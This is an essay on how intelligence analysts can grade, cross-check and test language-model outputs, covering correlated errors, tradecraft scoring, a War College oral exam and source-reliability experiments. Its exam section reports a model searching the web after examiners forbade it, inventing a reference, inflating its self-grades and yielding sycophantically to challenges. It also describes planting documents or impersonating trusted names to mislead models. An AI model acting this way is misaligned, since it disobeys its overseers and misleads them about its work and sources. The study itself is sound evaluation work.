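In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison (2026) separates outputs by how easily people can check them. AI-facilitated outputs come from tasks that analysts could do themselves given enough time, such as sorting a large collection of documents. Analysts can check these by doing a sample by hand. AI-generated outputs come from patterns that people would probably not have found on their own, so there may be no manual result to compare them with. For these, an analyst has to ask whether the tool suits the question, whether its training data resemble the data at hand, and what the output represents, such as a description or a prediction.

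The paper is a preprint that argues for better training of analysts and reports no experiment. It also covers AI tools in general, and it acknowledges that the two categories often occur together. With a language model they can occur in one sentence. "Three reports place the battalion at the railway station, which suggests an attack within days" begins with something an analyst can check in ten minutes and ends with something that nobody can check until the days have passed. (An analyst could have made the same prediction by hand, but a second unsupported prediction would not be much of a check.)

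A single grade for that sentence would hide the difference. An analyst needs at least three judgements, and each calls for a different check.

| What the analyst grades | The question | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Are the underlying reports reliable and credible? | Carry over the grades they already have, and look for a common origin |
| Extraction | Does the output represent the reports accurately and completely? | Compare it with the reports, including any that it omits |
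| Inference | Does the conclusion follow from them? | Look for missing steps and other explanations |

Robert Dover, a professor at the University of Hull, makes a similar proposal in an article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank. He wants analysts to state their confidence in the prompt, the model and its output, as well as in the underlying intelligence. He also wants each phase of the assessment to have a log that others can test, so that they can see where a judgement came from.

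The documents need their own grade because a model can accurately repeat unreliable material. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes an experiment in which models from three vendors read uniformly corrupted documents. The models agreed with one another at a rate of 0.96 but were wrong 99% of the time.

Suppose a model writes, "The brigade has left its barracks and will attack within days." The reports behind it are mostly B2, so the documents are fairly good. They say that only one battalion has left, so the extraction is poor. None of them mentions an attack, and an exercise would explain the move equally well, so the inference is also poor. If the analyst marked the whole sentence C3, a reader could not tell which parts were weak. With separate grades for the documents, the extraction and the inference, the reader can keep the reports, change "brigade" to "battalion" and discard the prediction.

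The weakest part of the chain limits its overall reliability the most. Suppose, with invented figures, that another output's documents have a 90% chance of being right, the extraction has a 95% chance of being faithful to them, and the inference has a 60% chance of being sound if the first two hold. The chance that all three hold is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 51%. Finding almost perfect documents, at 99%, would raise this only to 56%, whereas improving the inference to 80% would raise it to 68%.

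Assigning three grades takes longer than assigning one, and Dover accepts that careful use of language models will not save labour in the short to medium term. Some of the extra work is avoidable, because the documents usually arrive with grades and an agency can estimate how faithful a model's extractions are by checking a sample for each task. Only the inference then needs fresh judgement every time. A harder problem is that people might not keep the three grades separate. Older experiments suggest that a source's letter grade influences how people judge the credibility of its report, and a good grade for the documents might likewise lead people to rate the inference too highly. None of the proposals described here includes a test of this.

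### What a second run adds

An analyst who doubts a model's answer can ask again, but how much a matching answer corroborates the first depends on whether the second run can make different mistakes. *A Framework for Evaluation of AI Outputs*, a guide from the training company OSINT Combine, says analysts should assess consistency, reliability and validity.

The following numbers are illustrative. An analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a second battalion has left its barracks. The model asserts claims of this kind 90% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false. It asserts that the battalion has left. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the claim is true becomes

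(0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.27 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 66%.

The analyst runs the model again and gets the same assertion. If the second run's errors were independent of the first's, the rates of 0.9 and 0.2 would each count twice:

(0.9² × 0.3) ÷ (0.9² × 0.3 + 0.2² × 0.7) = 0.243 ÷ 0.271 ≈ 90%.

But both runs use the same parameters and the same documents. Suppose instead that the second run repeats 97% of the first run's true assertions and 90% of its false ones. Then the chance is

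(0.9 × 0.97 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.97 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.262 ÷ 0.388 ≈ 68%.

The second run raises the probability that the claim is true by about two percentage points, but an analyst who treated it as independent would have raised it by 24. The model was 4.5 times as likely to make the first assertion if the claim was true as if it was false, but only 1.08 times as likely to repeat it (97 divided by 90). If a model always repeated its assertions, whether or not they were true, the repetition would provide no evidence.

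With the same figures, the chance that the assertion is true would fall from 66% to about 37% if a second run failed to repeat it. This would happen only about once in every twenty times that the first run made such an assertion, but the size of the drop makes a rerun more useful for finding weak answers than for confirming strong ones.

Real models do repeat their mistakes. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) asked three small models each of 600 questions three times. Every model gave the same answer all three times on more than 99% of the questions, although their accuracy ranged from 65% to 79%. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of zero, which minimises the randomness in choosing each token, so near-perfect repetition was to be expected.

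Ding's study allowed more randomness and drew 50 answers to each question. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the graduate-level questions, and an analyst who accepted those answers would have been wrong on 48% of them. Answers with more agreement were somewhat more likely to be right for every model and both sets of questions. A minority of the questions seemed ambiguous or had doubtful answer keys, which would exaggerate the error rate.

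### Do different models count as different sources?

If one model repeats its own errors, an analyst might ask a model from another company instead. This helps more than asking the same model again, but usually less than consulting an independent source would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

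Hossain and colleagues found the same tendency in recent systems. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56 on the first dataset, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 would mean that the models always failed together. To express this as a number of independent judges, the researchers used the formula

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r),

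where n is the number of models and r is the average correlation. Three models with a correlation of 0.56 come to 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. The formula measures how much independent information the group provides and does not predict how accurate a vote would be.

As a rough illustration, their correlation of 0.56 can be applied to the example of the second battalion. Suppose that a second company's model has the same rates of 90% and 20%, and that its errors correlate with the first model's at 0.56 for both true and false claims. If both models assert that the battalion has left, the chance that it has left is about 74%, compared with 68% from running one model twice and 90% from an independent source. The measured correlation comes from judging pairs of responses, so the correlation for factual claims about troop movements could be higher or lower.

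Faulty answer keys may account for some of the overlap. If a key is wrong, every model that gets the question right will appear to make the same mistake. This matters more for accurate models because they make fewer real mistakes. Hossain and colleagues tested for this by corrupting up to 10% of the answers, and the average correlation barely changed. But they report this check for ten weaker judges with many real errors, so it is less reassuring about three models that score 92%.

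Forecasting is closer to what all-source analysts do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

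The figure of 0.77 probably overstates the problem. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. By this measure, two forecasters who independently said 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would depend only on the outcomes. The human figures also come from other research rather than from these questions. The shared lean towards "yes" is better evidence of the problem, and for an agency that issues warnings it could mean three models raising the same false alarm.

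Voting among models also helps less when they make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting could not identify which. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also found that the best single model outperformed the panel.

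Nee and colleagues found that a simple vote among seven older models scored 88.6%, while the best single model scored 95.3%. When they weighted each model's vote by its record on other questions, including its record in the same subject, the group scored 96.2%. This gives some support to the three officers' advice to choose a model by its record on the specific task, although the weighted vote beat the best model by less than one percentage point.

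Agreement between models can be valuable when their errors differ enough. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that consensus among independently trained models can outperform a specialised model that scores the steps of a solution, and that the decisive condition is the independence of their errors. Choosing only the best models may reduce that independence. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of small, freely downloadable ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose slightly, from 90% to 91.5%. The three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own, so the added independence did not fully make up for the small models' errors.

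All these models would be reading the same reports about the second battalion, so they could all repeat an error that began with one railway clerk talking to three people. A clear satellite picture of the barracks can also mislead, if the lorries are under cover or the battalion left on foot, but its errors would not come from the clerk. An analyst with one assertion from a model and an hour to spare would usually do better to request the picture, or open the report the model cited, than to ask two more models.

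## Do language models meet the standards set for human analysts?

American intelligence agencies have a scale for rating how well an analyst's report meets the nine tradecraft standards. When two researchers used it to rate reports by Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, the models did well at arguing a case and badly at showing what the case was based on. In early 2026, four commercial models passed an oral examination designed for senior military officers. Models did less well on narrower tests on historical wars, cyber attacks and time series, though most of those results came from models that companies have since replaced.

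### Marking a model's report

ODNI has not published its scale, but *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) describes it as a 26-page guide for evaluators. A rater adds comments and marks the report from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each standard except accuracy. The levels for accuracy are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which seem to describe how firmly the analyst states a judgement rather than whether it came true. Two raters agree on the marks, and a third checks them.

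*An Evaluation of Large Language Models Using Analytic Tradecraft Standards* used the scale to compare the two models with human analysts. John Borek, who teaches intelligence analysis at the University of New Hampshire, and Seth Marcotte, a recent graduate of the same programme, conducted the study with support from ODNI. According to the university's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty, and distinguish facts from assumptions and judgements. They scored highest for analysing alternatives, showing relevance and implications, and arguing clearly and logically.

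The university's summary omits the scores, the model versions, the number of reports and the identity of the raters. It therefore supports a claim about which standards were hardest for the models, but not about how far they fell short of the human analysts. The models date from the start of 2026 at the latest, and are probably older because academic journals take a long time to publish.

Suppose a model writes of the brigade at the border, "The brigade is moving to the border to prepare an attack, although an exercise remains possible." The sentence is clear, matters to a commander and includes an alternative. But it does not separate what the reports describe, the departure of one battalion, from the model's assumptions and judgement. A version that met the harder standards might read, "Two usually reliable sources report that one battalion left by rail on Tuesday, but they may share an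 origin. We assume that the rest of the brigade will follow. An attack within a week is unlikely." This version is clumsier but more useful, because if the other battalions turn out to be still in barracks, the reader knows which assumption has failed.

In 2024, McMahon set out what an AI tool would need to do to meet two of the nine standards, though he reported no test of a model. In his example, a surveillance team watches a suspected spy who drives through red lights, goes the wrong way down a one-way street and stops at the roadside. The tool should report those facts before it calls the driving evasive, and it should cite a source that supports the interpretation. If a later report showed that someone else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion.

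McMahon also wanted the tool to separate evidence from assumptions in every alternative explanation, and to explain why the alternative was less persuasive. Gemini and Copilot did well on alternatives but badly on separating facts from judgements, which would hardly be possible under that rule. The official scale marks the two standards separately, so a model might get credit for listing an exercise, a feint and a routine rotation without connecting any of them to the reports.

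It is unclear from the university's summary whether the models received source reports or only a question. A model that receives only a question has no reports to describe, so it would do badly on source quality however capable it was. An agency could fix that with retrieval. If the models had the reports but didn't distinguish them from their own conclusions, the agency would need different instructions, different training or a different model.

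### How far to trust the marks

The scale has had little public testing. Experiments by the SWARM Project, a research group Van Gelder belongs to, found poor agreement between individual raters. Agreement became reasonable when the researchers combined the marks of three raters who had worked independently. The raters also said that the scale encouraged box-ticking. A tired rater may check that a report has a passage separating facts from assumptions without checking whether it separates them properly.

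Fluent text may make this worse. The CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* carried a warning in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) that confident language and structured arguments can make it harder to judge whether a writer understands the subject. Fluency probably inflates marks for argument more than marks for sourcing, because good prose can look like good reasoning but cannot supply a missing description of a source. The low marks for Gemini and Copilot are for this reason somewhat better evidence than the high ones. (If the raters knew which reports came from a machine, they may also have marked those reports down.)

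The same article raises the concern that models may push analysts towards the most common interpretation of events, when the standards value dissent. The scale cannot detect this. One report by a model could contain three sensible alternatives and earn full marks, but if forty analysts use that model, they may all consider the same three.

Adding up the marks would hide the pattern that Borek and Marcotte found. Van Gelder did not know whether ODNI calculates totals, but his own group did. Each of the eight numbered standards is marked from 0 to 3, so the maximum is 24. A report that gets 0 for sources, uncertainty and separating facts from judgements, and 3 for the other five standards, totals 15. Nobody could responsibly use that report, yet one that is good on all eight standards, with 2 for each, totals only 16. Van Gelder discusses a rule under which a report could not count as excellent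 overall unless its reasoning was excellent and everything else at least good. An agency that wants to use models would do better with a minimum for each standard than with a total.

### Four models before an examining board

The US Army War College teaches strategy to senior officers, who take an oral examination at the end of their core courses. The examiners choose three questions from a list of twelve that the student has seen. The student gives a five-minute answer to each, and then faces ten minutes of unseen questions. The examiners grade how well the student integrates course concepts, thinks strategically and communicates. To pass, the student needs at least a B in all three.

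*Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes a pilot called MilBench, in which three faculty panels gave this examination to four models in February and March 2026. The examiners asked each model two or three of the listed questions aloud and gave it no syllabus or readings. The grades below are averages on the college's scale, where 4.33 is an A+.

| Model | Average grade | Letter | Range | Category grades |
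|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 | A | 3.33–4.33 | 16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 | B+ | 2.67–3.67 | 15 |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 | B+ | 3.00–3.67 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 | B+ | 3.00–3.67 | 13 |

No examiner failed a model on the examination as a whole. However, ChatGPT's lowest category grade was 2.67 (B−), which is below the minimum for students. The panel may have agreed on a higher grade afterwards, but a student left with a B− would have failed.

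Claude's lead was statistically significant, with a probability below one in a thousand that chance alone would produce differences this large. That figure overstates the evidence because the calculation treats every category grade as a separate observation. An examiner who likes an answer will tend to raise all three of its grades, and only three panels produced the whole table. Claude came first with all three. If the four models were equally good and the panels independent, the chance of every panel preferring the same model would be ¼ × ¼, or one in sixteen. This cruder calculation doesn't account for the size of Claude's lead, so the strength of the evidence probably lies between these two estimates.

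All eight examiners knew they were grading AI systems, and they did not examine students alongside the models for comparison. They also disagreed considerably. One called a model's performance among the best in five years, while other comments went as low as "barely passing". One examiner gave grades averaging in the A range and then, in a survey, predicted grades from below average to failing. Length may also have affected the grades, since Claude spoke for nine or ten minutes on its opening answers to one panel, while the other models usually stopped within a minute.

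The follow-up questions exposed most of the weaknesses. ChatGPT described an outdated procurement process as current, searched the internet after the examiners had forbidden it, and invented a reference to the college's curriculum. Gemini confused the Army's operational concept with the one for all the services. It also graded itself A, A and A−, while the faculty gave it B, B and B+. After 10 to 15 minutes, its answers became repetitive and its voice garbled. Grok's answers shrank to fragments by about the twentieth minute. Some of this may have come from the voice software rather than the models.

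All four models gave in when an examiner challenged them. When told that it had made a planning error, Claude immediately replied, "Of course. You're right." Boyce and colleagues acknowledge that students sometimes give in too. But an analyst who changes a judgement whenever a senior officer disapproves is of little use to that officer.

Gemini described Chinese activities in detail but avoided the word "China" until an examiner pressed it. ChatGPT kept to historical examples until the examiners told it to discuss current adversaries. The other two models named current adversaries freely. The omissions may reflect how the companies trained their commercial products more than what the models knew, but an intelligence report for a minister would normally name the adversary.

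### What an examiner hears and a rater reads

An oral examination tests how a model handles follow-up questions. If the model claims that a brigade will attack, an examiner can ask what it would expect to see if the move were only an exercise, then question any weak points in the reply. A rater with a finished report has only the text, which may read just as well even if the writer could not defend any of it. A single written report also would not show the decline over twenty minutes or the habit of giving way.

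The War College's grading guide, however, has no category for the quality of sources, the expression of uncertainty or the separation of facts from judgements. Gemini and Copilot did worst on these standards. The models taking the examination had no intelligence reports to draw on, so the panels could hardly have tested these skills. The 2026 passes are therefore no evidence that newer models have improved in these areas.

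A written report is also easier to check than an oral examination. Raters can follow each citation back to its source, and a second team can mark the same text without knowing who wrote it. Oral examinations vary between panels because the follow-up questions depend on the answers. Boyce and colleagues suggest that examiners grade anonymous transcripts in future. That would reduce bias, although the questioner would still know that a machine was answering.

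The War College's faculty also disagreed about what they wanted. One examiner gave Claude an A+ in every category for being so comprehensive and organised, while another preferred an opinion and a defence of it to encyclopedic knowledge. An intelligence agency would have to make the same choice. It would probably want encyclopedic knowledge in a background paper on the brigade's equipment, but in a warning it would want a judgement that holds up under questioning.

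### Narrower tests on war aims and cyber attacks

A test with reference answers avoids some of this subjectivity. For a 2025 thesis, Andrew Keith asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek to assess and categorise the political objectives of historical wars, then compared their answers with those of a human research team. According to *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*, from the Air Force's Air University, ChatGPT agreed with the team in 60% of cases and DeepSeek in 53%. The models also failed to give territorial defence the right priority. The university's summary does not state which versions of the models Keith used.

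These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many categories there were. A common correction for lucky agreement is

(observed agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance).

With two equally common categories, guessing would produce 50% agreement, so ChatGPT's corrected score would be 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.20, which is poor. With five, guessing would produce 20%, and the score would be 0.40 ÷ 0.80 = 0.50, which is moderate. It would also help to know how often two historians agree with each other, because war aims are a matter of interpretation and some of the disagreement may not be error. Air University takes the results as proof that current tools perform badly at strategic reasoning, but the two figures can't support so strong a conclusion.

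Extracting facts from a document leaves less room for interpretation. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) gave models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral 350 reports about hacking groups, many of which work for governments. From each report, the models had to extract the group's name, the date its campaign began, the software flaws it exploited and its method of attack.

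Earlier researchers had reported good results on this kind of task, but with very short texts. In one test, on sentences averaging 20 words, precision (the share of extracted items that are correct) was 0.89. The 350 reports averaged 3,009 words, and precision was 0.76, so about a quarter of what the models extracted was wrong. The studies used different texts and models, so length may not explain the whole difference. It plausibly contributed, though, because a long report on one group often mentions other groups that used the same method, and the models picked up those names too.

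Mezzi and colleagues also found that the models could give different answers to the same request and were too confident in them. Showing the models a few solved examples, or training them further on such reports, only partly improved the results. The reports covered groups known by 2020, so the models' training data probably included information about many of them. New reports about an unknown group could be harder for the models.

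Extraction is only one step of an analyst's work. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a test from the daily work of a large company's threat analysts. They objected that existing tests often used multiple-choice questions, which analysts rarely face, and gave answers credit for sharing words with a reference answer. In their test, a model decides which articles deserve attention, searches more deeply, and then drafts a report.

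*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the field, describes the test and its results. The models did adequately at sorting 488 articles. They did worse in the deeper search of 55 web pages, and worse again in the drafting. No model met the analysts' standard for complex attribution, which means working out who carried out an attack. The review specifically mentions GPT-4-class models, a generation that dates from 2023, so the failure may be weak evidence about newer ones. The models also worked without the tools and repeated steps that agents now use, and the company has not fully published its experts' criteria.

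The decline from sorting to drafting resembles what Borek and Marcotte found. In both cases, the models did worse where they had to keep track of what the evidence supported. However, the threat analysts judged the writing, its factual accuracy and whether its stated confidence was appropriate, so a well-argued draft that named the wrong culprit would fail. On the official intelligence scale, the same draft could still get full marks for argument.

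### Reading numbers over time

Analysts also have to make sense of measurements taken over time, such as the number of wagons in a rail yard each day for a year. The University of Virginia's *Testing Time* (2025) reports a test, called BEDTime, in which 13 models had to recognise, tell apart and write descriptions of such series. Models that work only with text did worst. Models that also process images did best, though imperfectly, because they can take in the shape of a chart. Models built for time series fell in between.

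An analyst can use this finding now by giving a chart, rather than a column of figures, to a model that accepts images. But describing a series is a smaller task than the University of Virginia's summary implies by referring to reconstructing events and identifying causes. A model could correctly report that the number of wagons doubled in March without being able to tell whether the cause was a military exercise or the harvest.

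The summary also states that the models' judgements often became more convoluted and less reliable when they had more time to reason. This would be a serious problem if it held for today's models, since developers now train many of them to reason at length before answering. The findings date from October 2025, however, and after a year they may be out of date.

### Which weaknesses have newer models overcome?

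Very few of these tests have a published repeat with newer models, so most of the weaknesses are neither confirmed nor fixed.

| Weakness | Models that showed it | Evidence from newer or different models |
|---|---|---|
| Describing sources, expressing uncertainty, separating facts from judgements | Gemini and Copilot, early 2026 or before | None on the official scale, and MilBench did not grade these skills |
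| Classifying war aims | ChatGPT and DeepSeek, 2025 or before | None |
| Extracting facts from long reports | OpenAI, Google and Mistral models, 2025 or before | None on the same 350 reports |
| Attributing cyber attacks | Models up to at least the GPT-4 class, in a test published in March 2026 | None, and nobody has run the test with agents |
| Describing time series | Text-only models, October 2025 or before | Models that process images did better in the same test |
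| Very short spoken answers | ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.2, early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 gave long, structured answers |
| Giving way to examiners | All four MilBench models, early 2026 | None with this examination |

The two improvements in the table come from a different kind of model and a different company's model in the same test, not from a later version of a model that had failed. Even the MilBench models are no longer current, since Hossain and colleagues' study of shared errors used successors to three of the four.

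Newer models have very likely improved at extraction, because developers can check every answer and train the model on its mistakes. It is harder to predict how well they meet the standards on sources and uncertainty. Training that rewards what human raters prefer could improve a model's arguments without improving its descriptions of the evidence, because raters can quickly recognise a good argument but have to open the reports to find a bad description of them.

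Repeating Borek and Marcotte's study could help show whether models lack skill or are trained for the wrong objective. Researchers would give several generations of one company's models the same graded reports and mark their assessments on each standard. If the marks for sourcing rose along with the marks for argument, the older models probably lacked skill, and waiting for a better model would be reasonable. If only the marks for argument rose, the company might be training its models to sound like good analysts.

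## Can language models tell good sources from bad or planted ones?

Language models can usually identify a disreputable source when asked about it directly. They are much less consistent when two documents disagree. In one recent experiment, some models gave nearly the same answers regardless of which source had the better record. An opponent who knows that an agency's models read open sources therefore has a reason to publish material for those models to read.

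### Rating 2,302 news outlets

An agency that collects from the open web needs reliability ratings for thousands of sites, similar to the letter grades in the Admiralty Code. NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, already produces such ratings. *MurkySky* (2025) explains that NewsGuard's journalists score each outlet on nine criteria, such as whether it avoids false content and identifies its advertising, and that a score of 60 or more counts as reliable. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) points out that the score describes the outlet and not any single article. Like the letter in a B2 rating, it doesn't show whether a particular story is true.

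Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, compared models' judgments with these ratings. They downloaded the homepages of 2,302 English-language outlets, removed the code and menus, and asked three models to label each outlet "reliable" or "unreliable" without defining either word. The journal version, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), extended the test to six models and kept the 2,286 outlets that all six classified.

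The models labelled as unreliable 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rates unreliable, but they also gave that label to too many other outlets. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick gave it to about a third of the reliable outlets and to roughly three-quarters of those that a second rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, gives medium credibility. The models also mislabelled reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suspect that the models fail to distinguish extremist language from misinformation because the two often occur together in the training text.

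For an intelligence agency, rejecting a good source may do more harm than accepting a bad one. If the only newspaper near the border reports troop trains and a model discards the paper as unreliable, no analyst will see the report.

### Criteria or reputation?

The models did almost as well when they saw only an outlet's web address. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed outlets and false labels, Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini from 0.79 to 0.77. A person who knows the BBC could also rate it without opening the site, so this does not prove that the models ignore a homepage when they have one. But their training text probably contained much about these outlets' reputations, perhaps including NewsGuard's ratings. Their agreement with NewsGuard is therefore weak evidence that they can assess an outlet without prior knowledge of it.

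A language model can't judge an outlet by its reputation if nobody has written about it. In examples from *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), Llama 3.3 gave one obscure site a low rating because it could find no information about it. The rating was correct, but an officer using the Admiralty Code would have given an unknown source an F (reliability cannot be judged), not an E (unreliable). The same model guessed from the web address of the *Witney Gazette* that it was a narrow local news site and gave it a medium rating, while Media Bias/Fact Check rates it high.

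Loru and colleagues also tested a more explicit process, in which agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash chose five criteria from a list of six, read a homepage and up to two articles, and scored each criterion before reaching a verdict. Fifty people without special training did the same. On 27 Italian outlets, the agents caught every unreliable one but again rejected many reliable ones, while the people's verdicts bore no clear relation to NewsGuard's. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first, though the agents' ranking may differ from what decided their verdicts. A newspaper's accuracy is hard to check from its front page, but in the team's earlier trial with 71 outlets, where agents could choose what to read, Gemini examined particular articles for only 21% of the outlets and GPT for 33%.

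*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of a source's name from that of its text. The researchers gave 12 mostly small models three articles on each of 3,855 news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked them to choose one. Swapping the outlets' names among the articles noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little, and sometimes made the skew worse.

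Newer models show a similar pattern with scientific papers. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to pick the best of ten papers for a query. They then swapped the authors, journals and citation counts between prestigious and obscure papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged. The recommendation changed in 39% of cases. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, but the changes tended to favour the papers with the more prestigious details. When told to ignore prestige, the models stopped mentioning it in their explanations much faster than they stopped favouring it in their choices, so an analyst who relied on the explanations would underestimate its effect.

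A language model can reasonably consider a source's reputation, as officers are meant to do under the Admiralty Code. But relying on reputation is a fault when the user has asked the model to judge the content, or when someone is falsely using the source's name.

### When two documents disagree

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites a finding that 57% of web queries return paragraphs that contradict each other. A model might resolve such a conflict by following the better source, the later event, the most frequent claim or the last passage. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) designed 500 scenarios to distinguish between most of these strategies.

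In the central test, two sources disagree about which of two things is true. One source was right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. Taking those records at face value, and assuming that the two answers start out equally likely and the sources err independently, the chance that the first source is right this time is

(7/8 × 4/8) ÷ (7/8 × 4/8 + 1/8 × 4/8) = 7/8.

The first product is the chance that the better source is right and the other wrong, and the last is the chance of the reverse. A reader who wants to be right should always side with the better source. If the researchers swap the two records and change nothing else, every answer should reverse, a change of 100 percentage points. The table gives results for six of the 13 models, with each change in points.

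| Model | Identified the better source | Change when records swapped | Change when event times swapped | Change when text order swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33.0 | 25.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 68.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 0.7 | 52.3 | 43.7 |

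All six models could say which source had the better track record, but only some acted on it. Believing the report of the later event is often sensible, because brigades move, but the order of the paragraphs is not a good reason to believe either source, and Qwen3.5-27B responded to that order far more than to either source's track record. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that settled the question, all six models scored about 97% or higher. An agency that tested models only on questions with a verified answer in the file would hardly notice the difference between them.

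The scenarios also included a version of the railway clerk problem, in which two people passed on either the same original observation or separate ones. This difference moved GPT-5.4's answers by 75 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42, so GPT-5.4 was more sensitive to a common origin, although it almost ignored track records.

The evidence on whether repetition sways models is mixed. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 older open-weight models (which anyone can download) contradictory facts about invented people and places, attributed to invented sources. The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Showing a social media user's claim twice reversed this preference and shifted the probability of the answer by about 30 percentage points on average. Two copies from two users shifted it by 34 points, but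 naming both users above a single copy shifted it by only 6. The models apparently responded to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it.

In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, by contrast, repeating a report moved Qwen3.5-27B's answers by only two points. Newer models may be less swayed by repetition, or the difference may come from the format, since Schuster and colleagues repeated whole tables and did not let the models reason before answering.

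It is less clear whether models follow the better-written document, because both experiments kept writing style out of the comparison. The nearest evidence comes from attempts to promote web pages in AI search engines. According to Jinadu and colleagues, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) made pages up to 40% more visible with additions such as statistics, quotations and authoritative phrasing, but Puerto and colleagues (2025) found such methods largely ineffective.

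### Does an explicit grade change the answer?

A reliability grade can change a model's answer, though the model may also need instructions on how to use it. Zhang and colleagues tested several additions on three Qwen models. Restating the facts about each source just before the question raised Qwen3.5-27B's response to swapped records from 1 point to about 26. Arranging the same facts in a ledger added nothing measurable. Adding a rule for how to weigh the evidence raised the response to 64 points, and a second model of the same size reached 65. The smallest model, with nine billion parameters, stayed below one point with every addition.

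Tests in other settings also support telling the model about its sources. According to *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), models without source information treated every retrieved document as equally valid, and their verdicts improved when they were given it. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) compares ways of settling conflicts between stored claims. Keeping the latest claim scored 67 out of 100, keeping the most frequent one scored 46, and letting a capable model read every statement scored 90. The paper's own system, which estimated each claim's reliability and applied Bayes' theorem, scored 100. In another test, when every source received the same reliability estimate, Bayesian updating did slightly worse than keeping the latest claim.

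None of these experiments used the Admiralty Code, but they suggest that printing "B2" beside a passage is unlikely to help much unless the agency also tells the model what B2 means and how to weigh a B2 report against two C3 reports. The code has no rule for weighing reports against each other, so someone would have to write one.

### Documents written for the model

*Don't Pick a Winner* recounts that in May 2024 an AI search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and eat a rock a day. It had accurately repeated a joke on a forum and a satirical article, neither of which was planted. An opponent who wanted an analyst to see a false report about the brigade would take more care, and could publish it wherever the agency's system was likely to search.

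Checking documents against what the model learnt in training offers limited protection. *Don't Pick a Winner* found that a false document increased the disagreement between document and model, but the disagreement was just as large when the model was wrong. For secret or recent events, the model may have learnt nothing relevant. The system also may not read the whole page. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), models with identical search results answered between 3% and 76% of questions without opening a page, relying on the short extracts that the search returned. A short extract can easily leave out the line that identifies an article as satire.

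Schuster and colleagues' results suggest that a claim copied across many sites could outweigh one from a better source, at least with some models. An opponent could also imitate a trusted name. Khan and colleagues found that one small model chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% of the time under its social media handle. The model saw only the name and could not check who was using it. The researchers warn that this invites impersonation, although they did not test an attack. Even a model that follows track records perfectly will follow a source that has built up its record with true but trivial reports.

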